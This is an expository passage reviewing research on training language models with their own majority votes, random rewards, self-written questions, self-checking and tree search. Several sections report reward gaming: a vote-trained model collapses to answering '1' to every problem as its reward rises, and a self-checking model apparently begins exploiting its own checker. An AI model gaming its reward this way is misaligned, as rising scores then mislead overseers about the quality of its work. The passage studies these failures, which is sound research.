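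Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Job*, propose a way to separate better reasoning from better formatting. A benchmark counts an answer as accurate only if it is both correct and well-formed. If well-formed answers are at least as likely to be correct as the rest, the true improvement in reasoning is at least

$$P(\text{accurate after})-\frac{P(\text{accurate before})}{P(\text{well-formed before})}.$$

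Suppose that only 40% of the small model's answers to the easiest problems were well-formed before training (an invented figure). Its reasoning could then have been correct up to 65% of the time, and only about 6 of the 45 points gained would certainly reflect better reasoning. Hübotter and colleagues found a substantial improvement by this measure, but they tested a method that trains on problems with known answers instead of majority votes.

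### Rewards that carry no information

If voting mainly brings out existing ability, a much worse reward might produce some of the same gains. Rulin Shao and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by assigning rewards at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with faulty rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

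The effects of random rewards should cancel out over many answers. Shao and colleagues argue that they don't because reinforcement learning algorithms clip large changes in probability, which strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which helps with maths.

Others suspect the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve memorised answers rather than work them out. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions both accounts. Its experiments used training problems that it argues Qwen had not seen, and it found that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. According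 to *Checking the Checkers*, the question remains open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

The effect also occurs in models other than Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems after training with random rewards. Its training questions were strings of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning. The instruction alone elicited useful habits, which random updates could reinforce. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

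Random rewards therefore make a good baseline for votes. Wu and colleagues trained two models with each kind of reward, and tested them on maths and on two kinds of logic puzzle:

| Model and test | Before | Random rewards | Votes | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 10.2 | 2.8 | 42.6 |
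| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 37.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 67.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 21.0 |

On MATH-500, Qwen gained 28.6 points from training on majority votes and 16.7 from training on random rewards, a difference of about 12 points. On the Operation puzzles, which ask the model to apply newly defined mathematical operations, Qwen gained only 3 points more from votes than from random rewards, and Llama did slightly worse with votes.

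### Votes need a model that is already nearly right

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to model-task alignment, which they measure by how often a model answers correctly at least once in several attempts. Weak or faulty rewards can produce large gains when that rate is high, but only rewards based on true answers work when it is low. They argue that memorisation is not the cause, because neither model could complete truncated Operation questions, yet both improved on them with random rewards and with majority-vote rewards.

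The SynLogic results show why prior ability matters much more when training with majority votes than with an answer key. Qwen began with 1.5% of its answers right. Training with an answer key can reinforce a correct answer that appears once in a hundred attempts, while training with majority votes reinforces it only if it is more common than every wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues also ran TTRL itself for 30 steps and recorded the accuracy of the initial majority vote among 16 samples, so we can check directly whether a model's single answers after training beat that vote. On MATH-500, Qwen's single answers rose from 40.8% to 62.1%, passing the initial vote's 54.2%, while Llama's rose from 32.5% to 41.2%, short of its initial vote's 46.3%. Both models passed their initial votes on Operation, Qwen with 55.6% against 46.0% and Llama with 83.6% against 73.6%, but neither did on SynLogic.

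So a model can surpass its original vote in experiments not run by TTRL's inventors, and with a model from another family. The starting scores are still a reason for caution, because differences in prompting and marking alone can be as large as the gains at issue. Zuo and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 60.5% on MATH-500, almost 20 points higher than Wu and colleagues did.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tracked individual problems to see where such gains come from. On MATH-500, Llama 3.2 3B learned to solve about 90% of the problems that its initial vote had got right, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct learned to solve nearly all of those that its own vote had got right. Both models also learned to solve some problems that their initial votes had got wrong, which is the kind of transfer that the example of questions A and B requires. This happened only occasionally, and the gains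 were partly offset by problems that the initial vote had got right but the trained model failed to solve.

### Votes against an answer key

Wang, Lu and colleagues reported in *TTPO* (August 2026) that training on majority votes could match training on an answer key. Their method penalises answers that disagree with the majority. For answers that agree, it trains the student to match a teacher's probabilities token by token. The teacher is the original model, given the winning answer in its prompt and run in thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The student writes its training answers with thinking mode off.

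They trained Qwen3 models on a separate set of problems and averaged the results over five maths competitions, with thinking switched on:

| Model | Before | Reinforcement learning, answer key | Distillation, answer key | TTPO, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.6 | 35.7 | 39.7 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.6 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 62.6 |

TTPO's leads over distillation with an answer key are small, and they can't be attributed to the labels alone. TTPO also adds penalties, weights individual tokens, and draws 64 answers per problem, while distillation draws one. The researchers reported each method's best checkpoint, and choosing that checkpoint requires an answer key.

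Most of the benefit seems to come from the teacher's thinking. On AIME 2026, the smallest model went from 37.8% to 46.5% when its teacher saw the winning answer, and to 45.8% when the teacher saw no answer. When the researchers trained it on the AIME 2026 problems themselves, the votes were wrong on about 85% of them but still produced a better student than the true answers did. Wang, Lu and colleagues explain that few of the model's answers to such hard problems match the truth, which leaves little to distil, whereas some always match the vote. If so, the vote helped mainly by supplying answers for the teacher to work on, and it hardly mattered that most of the labels were wrong.

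The penalties are less dependable. When the vote was wrong, about 79% of the answers that disagreed with it were also wrong. The rest were correct, but the method penalised them too.

With thinking off, the smallest student's average rose from 9.5% to 34.7%, level with the original model's 34.6% with thinking on. This meets the standard for matching, but the student may simply have learned to reason at length even with thinking off.

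Plain TTRL improved these newer models much less. When Wang, Lu and colleagues trained them directly on three recent competitions, TTRL added 1.4 to 2.3 points and TTPO added 3.7 to 7.2. TTRL's earlier 27-point gain was with an older model on an older test, AIME 2024.

Hübotter and colleagues saw larger gains from voting when they limited Qwen3 models to short answers without thinking. They compared voting with practice on related problems that had known answers. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, Qwen3-8B rose from 38.2% to 52.6% with voting and to 59.2% with practice. The stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which began at 55.1%, did better with voting, reaching 69.5% against 64.8% with practice. This reversal may be because a stronger model's majority answers are more often correct, but voting also had an advantage because it trained on the test questions themselves.

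Wang, Lu and colleagues also tracked Qwen3-1.7B as it trained on the problems of HMMT 2026, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students. The accuracy of its single answers rose to that of its majority vote among 12 samples before training. The vote also became more accurate during training, so later steps had better labels. However, longer training on votes can reverse such gains.

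## Why do gains from a model's own votes turn into losses?

TTRL's first experiments used small test sets. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, developed almost the same method at about the same time and ran it on much larger sets. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 answers to each problem and received a reward for each one that matched the majority answer. They tracked the accuracy of single answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, and repeated the training with true answers for comparison.

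With 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 from past AIME papers, training on votes worked about as well as training on true answers, and the best scores were roughly double those of the untrained model. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy also rose equally in both runs at first. The vote-trained model peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached. Then its accuracy collapsed while its reward rose sharply. By step 1,200 it responded to every problem with a few meaningless tokens and the answer 1. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH once training went beyond two passes through the data, and on DAPO with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

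### Full marks for a stock answer

The reward depends only on how well the answers to one question agree. If a model solves a problem in 24 of 32 attempts, its average reward is 0.75. If it writes "1" every time, all 32 answers agree and its average reward is 1, whatever the problem was. Solving every problem every time would give the same reward, but that is far harder to learn than writing "1".

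A model that settled on a different wrong answer for each question would also get the full reward. So the reward explains why the model's answer to each question stops depending on what is correct, but not why the model ends up giving the same answer to every question.

### From a lead to near certainty

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what vote rewards do to a single question. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) As usual when a model learns from scores with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for straying, the exact solution multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Here $r$ is 1 for responses that give the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the two groups get weights of $p\,e^{1/\beta}$ and $1-p$, and dividing by their sum gives

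$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

Each update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40% has odds of 2 to 3, which become 4 to 3, 8 to 3 and 16 to 3 over three updates. Its probability rises to 57%, 73% and then 84%, whether the answer is right or wrong.

The probability keeps rising because each update measures the penalty from the latest model. If the penalty always referred to the original model, the answer would stop at 57%. But a penalty of that kind has to be strong to matter. He and colleagues tried one with $\beta=0.005$, and it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. At that setting the formula's multiplier is $e^{200}$, which allows near certainty in a single update. (Their own explanation is that the reward and the penalty pull in opposite directions, so training swings between them.)

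They also prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance from $p$ to $p'$. The proof uses this second assumption, but the main text states a weaker one, that $p$ rises at every step, which does not guarantee convergence to 1. For example, a probability that goes from 40% to 45%, 47.5%, 48.75% and so on rises forever without reaching 50%.

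The speed of convergence depends on the same fraction. If each update covers a fraction $\eta$ of the distance, then near the end it multiplies the remaining doubt, $1-p$, by

$$1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta}).$$

The theorem's rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ applies only to full updates, and real training takes partial ones. With $e^{1/\beta}=2$, each full update halves the doubt, while an update that covers a tenth of the distance reduces it by 5%.

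Both assumptions held in a small test. He and colleagues trained a model on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 answers per vote. The leading answer to each problem started with between 6.6% and 15.1% of the votes, so most samples disagreed with it. None of these answers lost its lead, and after 50 training steps each had between 98.5% and 99.8% of the votes.

*JURY-RL* (2026) points out that GRPO's reward scaling adds to the pressure towards the majority answer. When 31 of 32 answers agree, each of them gets a score of +0.18, and the one that disagrees gets −5.6. If that one answer is correct, GRPO penalises it 31 times as strongly as it reinforces each wrong answer.

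To see how often training corrects a mistake, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time, with a reward based on confidence instead of votes. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model's most likely answer stayed right or wrong. It changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one.

### Five rewards and their failures

Votes are one of several ways to reward a model for being sure of itself. He and colleagues compared five of them by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, after tuning the settings for each:

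| Reward | What scores well | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A probable response as a whole | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty per token, on average | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Probable tokens, on average | Repetition |

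The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 90%, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 35% and one of 100 tokens has 0.003%, so the reward favours short responses. Averaging over the tokens removes this bias but favours repetition, because a phrase the model has just written is easy to predict and repeating it raises the average.

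Voting took longer to collapse than the probability and entropy rewards, and early in training it matched or beat training on true answers on all three test benchmarks. He and colleagues then combined the most stable settings they had found for voting and kept training, but the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse is inevitable for rewards of this kind. In some settings, however, training on self-certainty did not collapse, though it barely improved the model.

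Using more inference compute to sample more answers per vote made the model collapse sooner. With 32 answers per problem, it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, it collapsed within 220. With 8 or fewer, it lasted for a full pass through the data. He and colleagues suggest that a larger sample makes the majority signal stronger as well as more reliable.

### Why large training sets collapse

He and colleagues next varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, keeping training at 600 steps. The model collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. The pattern held when they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. Repetition can't be the cause of the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest.

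Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon gave a single answer to almost every problem. Once all its answers to a problem match, they earn the same reward and the model can learn nothing more from that problem, so training stops by itself with accuracy still high. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers differ.

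Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for why the undecided problems all drift towards the same answer. In his simplest model there are $N$ problems, each with two possible answers. The model's preference on problem $i$ is $z_i=u_i+\lambda v$, where $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ is a bias that affects all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the bias. On average, training changes the preference at the rate

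$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $F$ is the push that a vote gives towards the current favourite, and $\langle F\rangle$ is its average over all the problems. The first term is the push from the problem's own votes, which weakens as $N$ grows because each problem comes up less often. The second is the push from everybody else's votes, and it does not weaken.

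If half the problems favour each answer, the pushes cancel and the second term is zero. A chance bias towards one answer upsets this balance. That answer wins a few more votes on undecided problems, which strengthens the bias, which wins it more votes. With three votes per problem, a bias can grow in this way while the answers' probabilities lie between 21% and 79%, and outside that range the problems resist it. The result depends on whether the problems make up their minds before the bias takes over. The critical number of problems is roughly

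$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the chance bias and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less confident. Halving the strength of the shared bias allows about four times as many problems.

Ding also trained a small Transformer with vote rewards. Removing the shared direction from its output prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. A bonus for using all the answers equally often across a batch stopped the drift towards one answer, but the model collapsed along another shared direction and its accuracy still suffered. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) takes a similar view, relating whether votes can replace true answers to whether the votes' errors have something in common across a batch.

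The safe number of problems therefore depends on the task. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on only 64 ten-option exam questions, answering each with a single letter. It mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. This would fit Ding's theory if a preference for one letter carries over between questions more easily than a preference for one number in a worked solution.

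### Gains from wrong votes

Training a model on wrong answers chosen by its own votes does not always harm it when the training set is small. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 DAPO problems for which a wrong answer had received more than 40% of the model's votes. At most one or two of the labels were right early in training, and none were after 100 steps. The model became more confident in its wrong answers, but its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC improved.

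In a related test, He et al. trained the model on each of six problems for which the most rewarded answer was usually wrong. The model's answers to two other problems, which it had not trained on, went from wrong to right. They conclude that becoming more confident on one problem can help on another where the model's most likely reasoning happens to be correct. But these two problems were favourable choices, because they were the two that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. Better formatting, or habits that even random rewards can reinforce, may also explain part of the gains on AIME and AMC.

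There is better evidence that training on a small set can take a model beyond its original vote. He and colleagues let two untrained models vote with up to 1,024 samples per problem, and compared the results with single answers after TTRL:

| Model | Vote of 32 | Vote of 1,024 | One answer after TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 38.4% | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.2% | 50.8% | 68.1% |

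Increasing the samples from 32 to 1,024 lowered the smaller model's vote accuracy by about a point and raised the larger model's by 1.6 points. The trained models beat the 1,024-sample vote by 11.6 and 17.3 points, far more than extra samples seem likely to add. These gains meet the surpassing bar on the problems the models trained on, although part of them may come from learning to finish their answers. (The paper gives the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the last column matches TTRL's published results on AMC.)

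How long a model can train on votes also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 on DAPO, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning did not collapse during the run. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from reinforcement learning with true answers, so He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to choose a base model. Measuring that time requires the true answers, although they describe the test as needing no answer key, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards agree with those that true answers would give.

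### When the model also writes the questions

A model that runs out of training problems could write its own. In the system of Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, two copies of the same model take turns to learn. The Challenger writes maths questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers match the majority, the Challenger's reward is

$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

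minus a penalty for questions that resemble one another. A question on which five of the ten answers match earns 1, and one on which all ten match earns nothing. The Solver then trains on its majority answers to the questions that had between three and seven matches.

These are average maths scores after each round of training both copies:

| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
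|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and every model was still well above its starting point after the fourth. The largest model took longest to peak, but when He and colleagues used fixed questions, Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so size does not have a consistent effect.

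The labels' accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judged against a stronger model such as GPT-4, according to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*. The questions had become harder, so the drop does not mean that the Solver got worse. In *VisPlay* (2025), which applies the same idea to questions about images, estimated label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% while the model's accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 44% to 49%.

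R-Zero's choice of questions makes the problem worse. It discards questions on which eight or more answers match because the model has little left to learn from them, but these are the questions most likely to have correct labels. It also discards questions with fewer than three matches, which often have bad labels or make no sense. The compromise is still worthwhile, since training without any filter lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average by 1.7 points in maths and 4.5 points in general reasoning.

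*Learning What to Practice* (2026) tried to slow the decline by keeping a record of the Solver's errors and writing new questions to address them. Without the record, label accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. With it, accuracy on the same fifth-round questions was 72%. The maths average peaked at 72.3% in the fifth round with the record, compared with 69.5% in the third round without it, but still fell afterwards.

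### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used their true answers to find the best point to stop. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same step, so a small set of true answers can preserve most of the gain, though it can't add to it.

They also tried keeping the labels fixed. The untrained model voted on all the problems in advance, and the student trained on those labels throughout. A stock answer is then rewarded only if it happens to match the label, and training remained stable. The student did about as well as one that kept updating its labels. So on this training set the later votes added little, even though they were supposed to be how a student surpasses its first teacher.

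A third approach was to train only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Shafayat and colleagues selected these either by how often the untrained model was right or by the size of its majority, and the second method requires no answer key. The model did not collapse in three passes through the data, and it reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on true answers for the whole set. Ding's theory would predict this, since a shared bias has less effect on problems where the model is confident. But the average reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left little to learn, and they warn that longer training could still end in collapse.

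Several newer methods change the vote or what the model learns from it. SCOPE, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Majority Voting*, gives an answer more weight when the model was confident in the steps leading to it, so two high-confidence votes can outweigh three low-confidence ones. It also gives different groups of answers their own labels, so that the model doesn't commit to one answer too early. Across four models, SCOPE's average score on four maths benchmarks was 1.8 to 4.4 points higher than TTRL's. These results measure accuracy, not collapse, and SCOPE still gives a mistake more weight when the model is confident in it.

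*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) updates the model's reasoning but not the tokens of its final answer, and proves that this prevents collapse to one shared answer in its theoretical model. However, the method can still reward reasoning that leads to a wrong majority answer. Bonuses for varied answers can also prevent collapse if they are large enough, but in some runs of *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, a bonus that kept a fresh model from collapsing was too small to reverse a collapse that had already happened.

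Other models can also supply the votes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K solutions that agreed with a consensus of other models. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.5 points, compared with 10.5 when it was trained on true answers. The other models don't share all of its mistakes, but they may also know things it doesn't, so this experiment doesn't test what a model can learn from its own extra compute.

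### Checking an answer instead of counting votes

Voting also fails when a question has several right answers, because it rewards only the most common one. In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had the model check each distinct answer several times and gave extra reward to rare answers that passed. On a task of reconstructing three-dimensional structures, Qwen3-8B found 9% of the valid solutions after training on votes, 57% after training on its own checks, and 55% after training on true labels. On a set of maths problems with several solutions, checking also beat voting, 44% to 34%, but the untrained model found more solutions than either.

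He et al. tested self-checking on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. Finding a solution takes some searching, but checking one takes only arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, far more than the number at which training on the model's own votes had collapsed.

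The paper is unclear about what supplied the reward. It describes prompting the model to judge its own expressions as true or false, but then says that a ground-truth scoring program determined whether expressions were correct "for reward score computation". If that program had supplied the reward, the experiment would provide no evidence about self-checking.

Other details make it fairly clear that the model's own verdict was the reward. A separate run, labelled oracle supervision, used the true reward. The paper also calls the self-checking score the "proxy reward used during training" and reports how often rewards agreed with the truth. Agreement fell at around step 200 and then settled somewhere above 50%. If the rewards had come from the scoring program, they would have agreed every time. The program must have been used for the oracle run and the measurements.

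On this reading, the result is encouraging, because the share of truly correct expressions kept rising and the agreement recovered, even though its early fall suggests that the model had begun to exploit its own checker. Both models ended up more accurate than they did with the trajectory-level entropy reward. He and colleagues didn't compare checking with majority voting on these puzzles, so the experiment can't show that gains from checking last longer than gains from voting.

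The quality of the checker mattered a great deal. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two checking prompts. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The reliability of self-checking therefore depended on the model in this experiment, although He et al. present it as an example of an external reward, one whose reliability is independent of the model. A few lines of code could have checked every expression without error.

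## What changes when an outside checker grades the search?

When a program can check an answer, the model no longer has to judge its own work. The simplest way to use the program is to have the model write many solutions to each problem, discard those that fail the check, and train the student on the rest. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes how STaR (2022) and its successors did this repeatedly, fine-tuning a model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the correct final answer. One successor, ReST-EM, is named after expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between filling in missing data with the current model and refitting the model to the completed data. In ReST-EM, the missing data are the worked solutions.

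An outside checker's verdict replaces the model's own score in the filter that Song and colleagues studied. Every label kept has passed the check, so on a problem that the student solves 30% of the time, filtering raises label accuracy from 30% to 100%. On question B from the voting example, where a vote among many samples always picks the wrong answer, a checker picks the right one.

A checker that looks only at final answers can accept solutions with bad reasoning. If a model solves a problem with sound reasoning once in 1,000 attempts but reaches the right answer by a mistake or a guess once in 100, about 10 in 11 accepted solutions are flawed. Software tests are harder to pass by luck, because a program has to give the right output for many inputs.

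### What a rare success costs

The chance that at least one of $n$ samples passes is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Chance that one sample passes | 64 samples | 4,096 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Extra compute matters most in the middle of this table. At a success rate of one in 1,000, a problem that would almost always go unlabelled on the smaller budget almost always gets a correct label on the larger one. At one in a million the larger budget hardly helps, and at zero no budget helps.

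*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning with an outside checker (RLVR) runs into the same limit. If every answer in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from the problem. When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, all the answers in a group of 16 fail 98% of the time.

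But the chance of solving a problem can change from round to round, because practice on easier problems may help with harder ones, as with questions A and B.

### Searching over sentences

Plain sampling starts every solution from scratch. A tree search can keep a promising beginning and try several ways to continue it, which could save a lot of work. If a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time, a complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average. If something could recognise each correct step as soon as the model wrote it, the model would need about four tries per step, or about 20 attempted steps in all.

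In Go, the value network does that recognising. Text is harder to search. A Go player has at most 362 possible moves, while a language model typically chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, and a solution can run to thousands of tokens. Researchers therefore usually treat a whole sentence or reasoning step as one move and have the model propose a handful of candidates. A good step that the model doesn't propose never enters the search tree. Several candidates may also be the same step in different words, whereas different moves in Go always produce different positions.

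An unfinished solution is also hard to value. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that a model writing a long chain of reasoning often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a mistake halfway through need not spoil the result. One can estimate a step's value by finishing the solution from there many times, much as the Hex search played out games, but that takes a lot of compute. When *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tried this on a maths problem, a single tree used up to 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and could take half an hour, whereas AlphaGo Zero ran its 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds. The search also kept backtracking, even from steps it had already given a value of 1.0.

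### Four rounds of tree search in mathematics

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the loop work with small models on 747,000 maths problems with known answers. At $100 a tree, one tree per problem would have cost about $75 million. The team kept costs down by using a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and running 16 passes of the search on most problems.

The model writes each step in both words and Python code, and the search discards any step whose code fails to run. When a pass reaches a final answer, every step on the path gains a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. For each problem, the student then trains on the two correct solutions whose steps have the highest average values.

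Guan and colleagues trained a second network to score unfinished solutions. They found that the step values were too noisy to use as exact targets, since even an expert would struggle to say how much better one correct step is than another. So they used the values only to pick out the best and worst steps at each point, and trained the network to prefer the best ones. From the third round on, the network guided the search that produced the training data.

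These are the percentages of problems solved in each round. The "with search" columns show the new model and scorer working together without an answer key:

| Round | MATH, model alone | MATH, with search | AIME 2024, model alone | AIME 2024, with search | Training problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 58.8 | – | 0.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 60.2 |
| 2 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 10.0 | 43.3 | 66.6 |
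| 3 | 75.8 | 87.0 | 16.7 | 46.7 | 77.9 |
| 4 | 78.4 | 89.4 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 90.3 |

Without search, the model improved in every round. After the fourth, it did better without search than the first round's model did with search, on both of these benchmarks and on five of the seven that Guan and colleagues used. This counts as surpassing, but the standard was low because the first scorer was unreliable. Without search, the final model still fell well short of the second round's model with search.

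The first round's solutions came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 236-billion-parameter model that scores 75.3% on MATH by itself, not from the small model being trained. In the later rounds, the small model produced its own training data, which added 8.8 points and raised its score above the larger model's. The gains look smaller next to Qwen's own fine-tuned version of the same 7-billion-parameter model, which scores 82.6% on MATH without search, although it scores only 6% on AIME.

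Much of the improvement with search came from the scorer. When Guan and colleagues kept the first round's model and replaced only its scorer with later versions, accuracy on MATH rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. Upgrading the model too added another 2.4 points.

One experiment tested whether tree search made better training data than plain sampling. It trained the same starting model on correct solutions that the third-round model had produced in different ways. The trained model scored 72.4% on MATH with randomly chosen correct solutions, 73.4% with the best correct solutions from 32 samples, as picked by a separate scorer, and 78.4% with solutions from the tree search. On AIME, the scores were 10.0%, 13.3% and 26.7%. But the search had a larger budget. It made up to 128 extra passes on problems it failed to solve at first, and sometimes built several trees. Some of its lead may therefore come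 from solving harder problems, which more plain samples might also have solved.

The answer key had errors too. To get more hard problems, Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write new ones and kept those on which at least three of ten GPT-4 solutions agreed, a weak form of majority vote. When they checked 20 of the problems that remained unsolved after the fourth round, the key was wrong for 19. A wrong key mostly wastes compute by rejecting correct solutions, but it also accepts any solution that makes the same mistake.

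### Why DeepSeek gave up on the tree

DeepSeek tried a similar loop and abandoned it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it had the model mark off separate reasoning steps, searched over those steps with a value model as guide, and trained both models on the results. To keep the search manageable, DeepSeek capped the number of continuations from each step, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model, which guided every step of the search, was also hard to train well enough for each round to improve on the last. The report found that search could improve answers when a good value model already existed, and it stresses that DeepSeek's failure does not prove the approach unworkable.

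The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both report that precise step values are hard to learn. Guan and colleagues avoided this problem by learning only which steps were better. They also worked only on maths, where running code could filter out some bad steps. Their four rounds on one 7-billion-parameter model do not show whether the method would keep working in a much larger training run.

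DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning with a reward for the whole response, based on an answer key or software tests. This raised its largest model to 77.9% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek also reports 22.3% for Qwen2-Math-7B after the same kind of training, which is a fairer comparison with rStar-Math. The slightly newer 7-billion-parameter model in rStar-Math reached 26.7% without search. That difference is about one problem on a 30-problem exam, so tree search had no clear advantage over rewarding correct answers.

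DeepSeek's models learned to search within a single response. During training, they began to write longer answers in which they checked steps, backtracked and tried other approaches. On one set of competition problems, the finished model averaged 8,793 tokens of thinking per problem. Part of its improvement therefore comes from using more inference compute per answer, which the person with the flash cards was not allowed to do.

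### When the scorer throws away the right path

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much damage an imperfect scorer can do. They used beam search, a simpler method than MCTS. At each step the model proposes several continuations of every path, the scorer ranks them, and the search keeps only the best. One scorer estimated how likely an unfinished solution was to end in the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct.

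They compared search with plain sampling when both produced the same number of complete solutions, and counted a problem as solved if any of those solutions was right. This table shows the search's lead in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B and the scorer that predicts final success:

| MATH problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
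| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, with none in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The search did better than plain sampling everywhere when each method produced one solution, but worse everywhere when each produced 32. The gap at 32 was widest on hard problems, where search should be most useful. The search also used more compute per solution, because it generated eight candidates for every path it kept.

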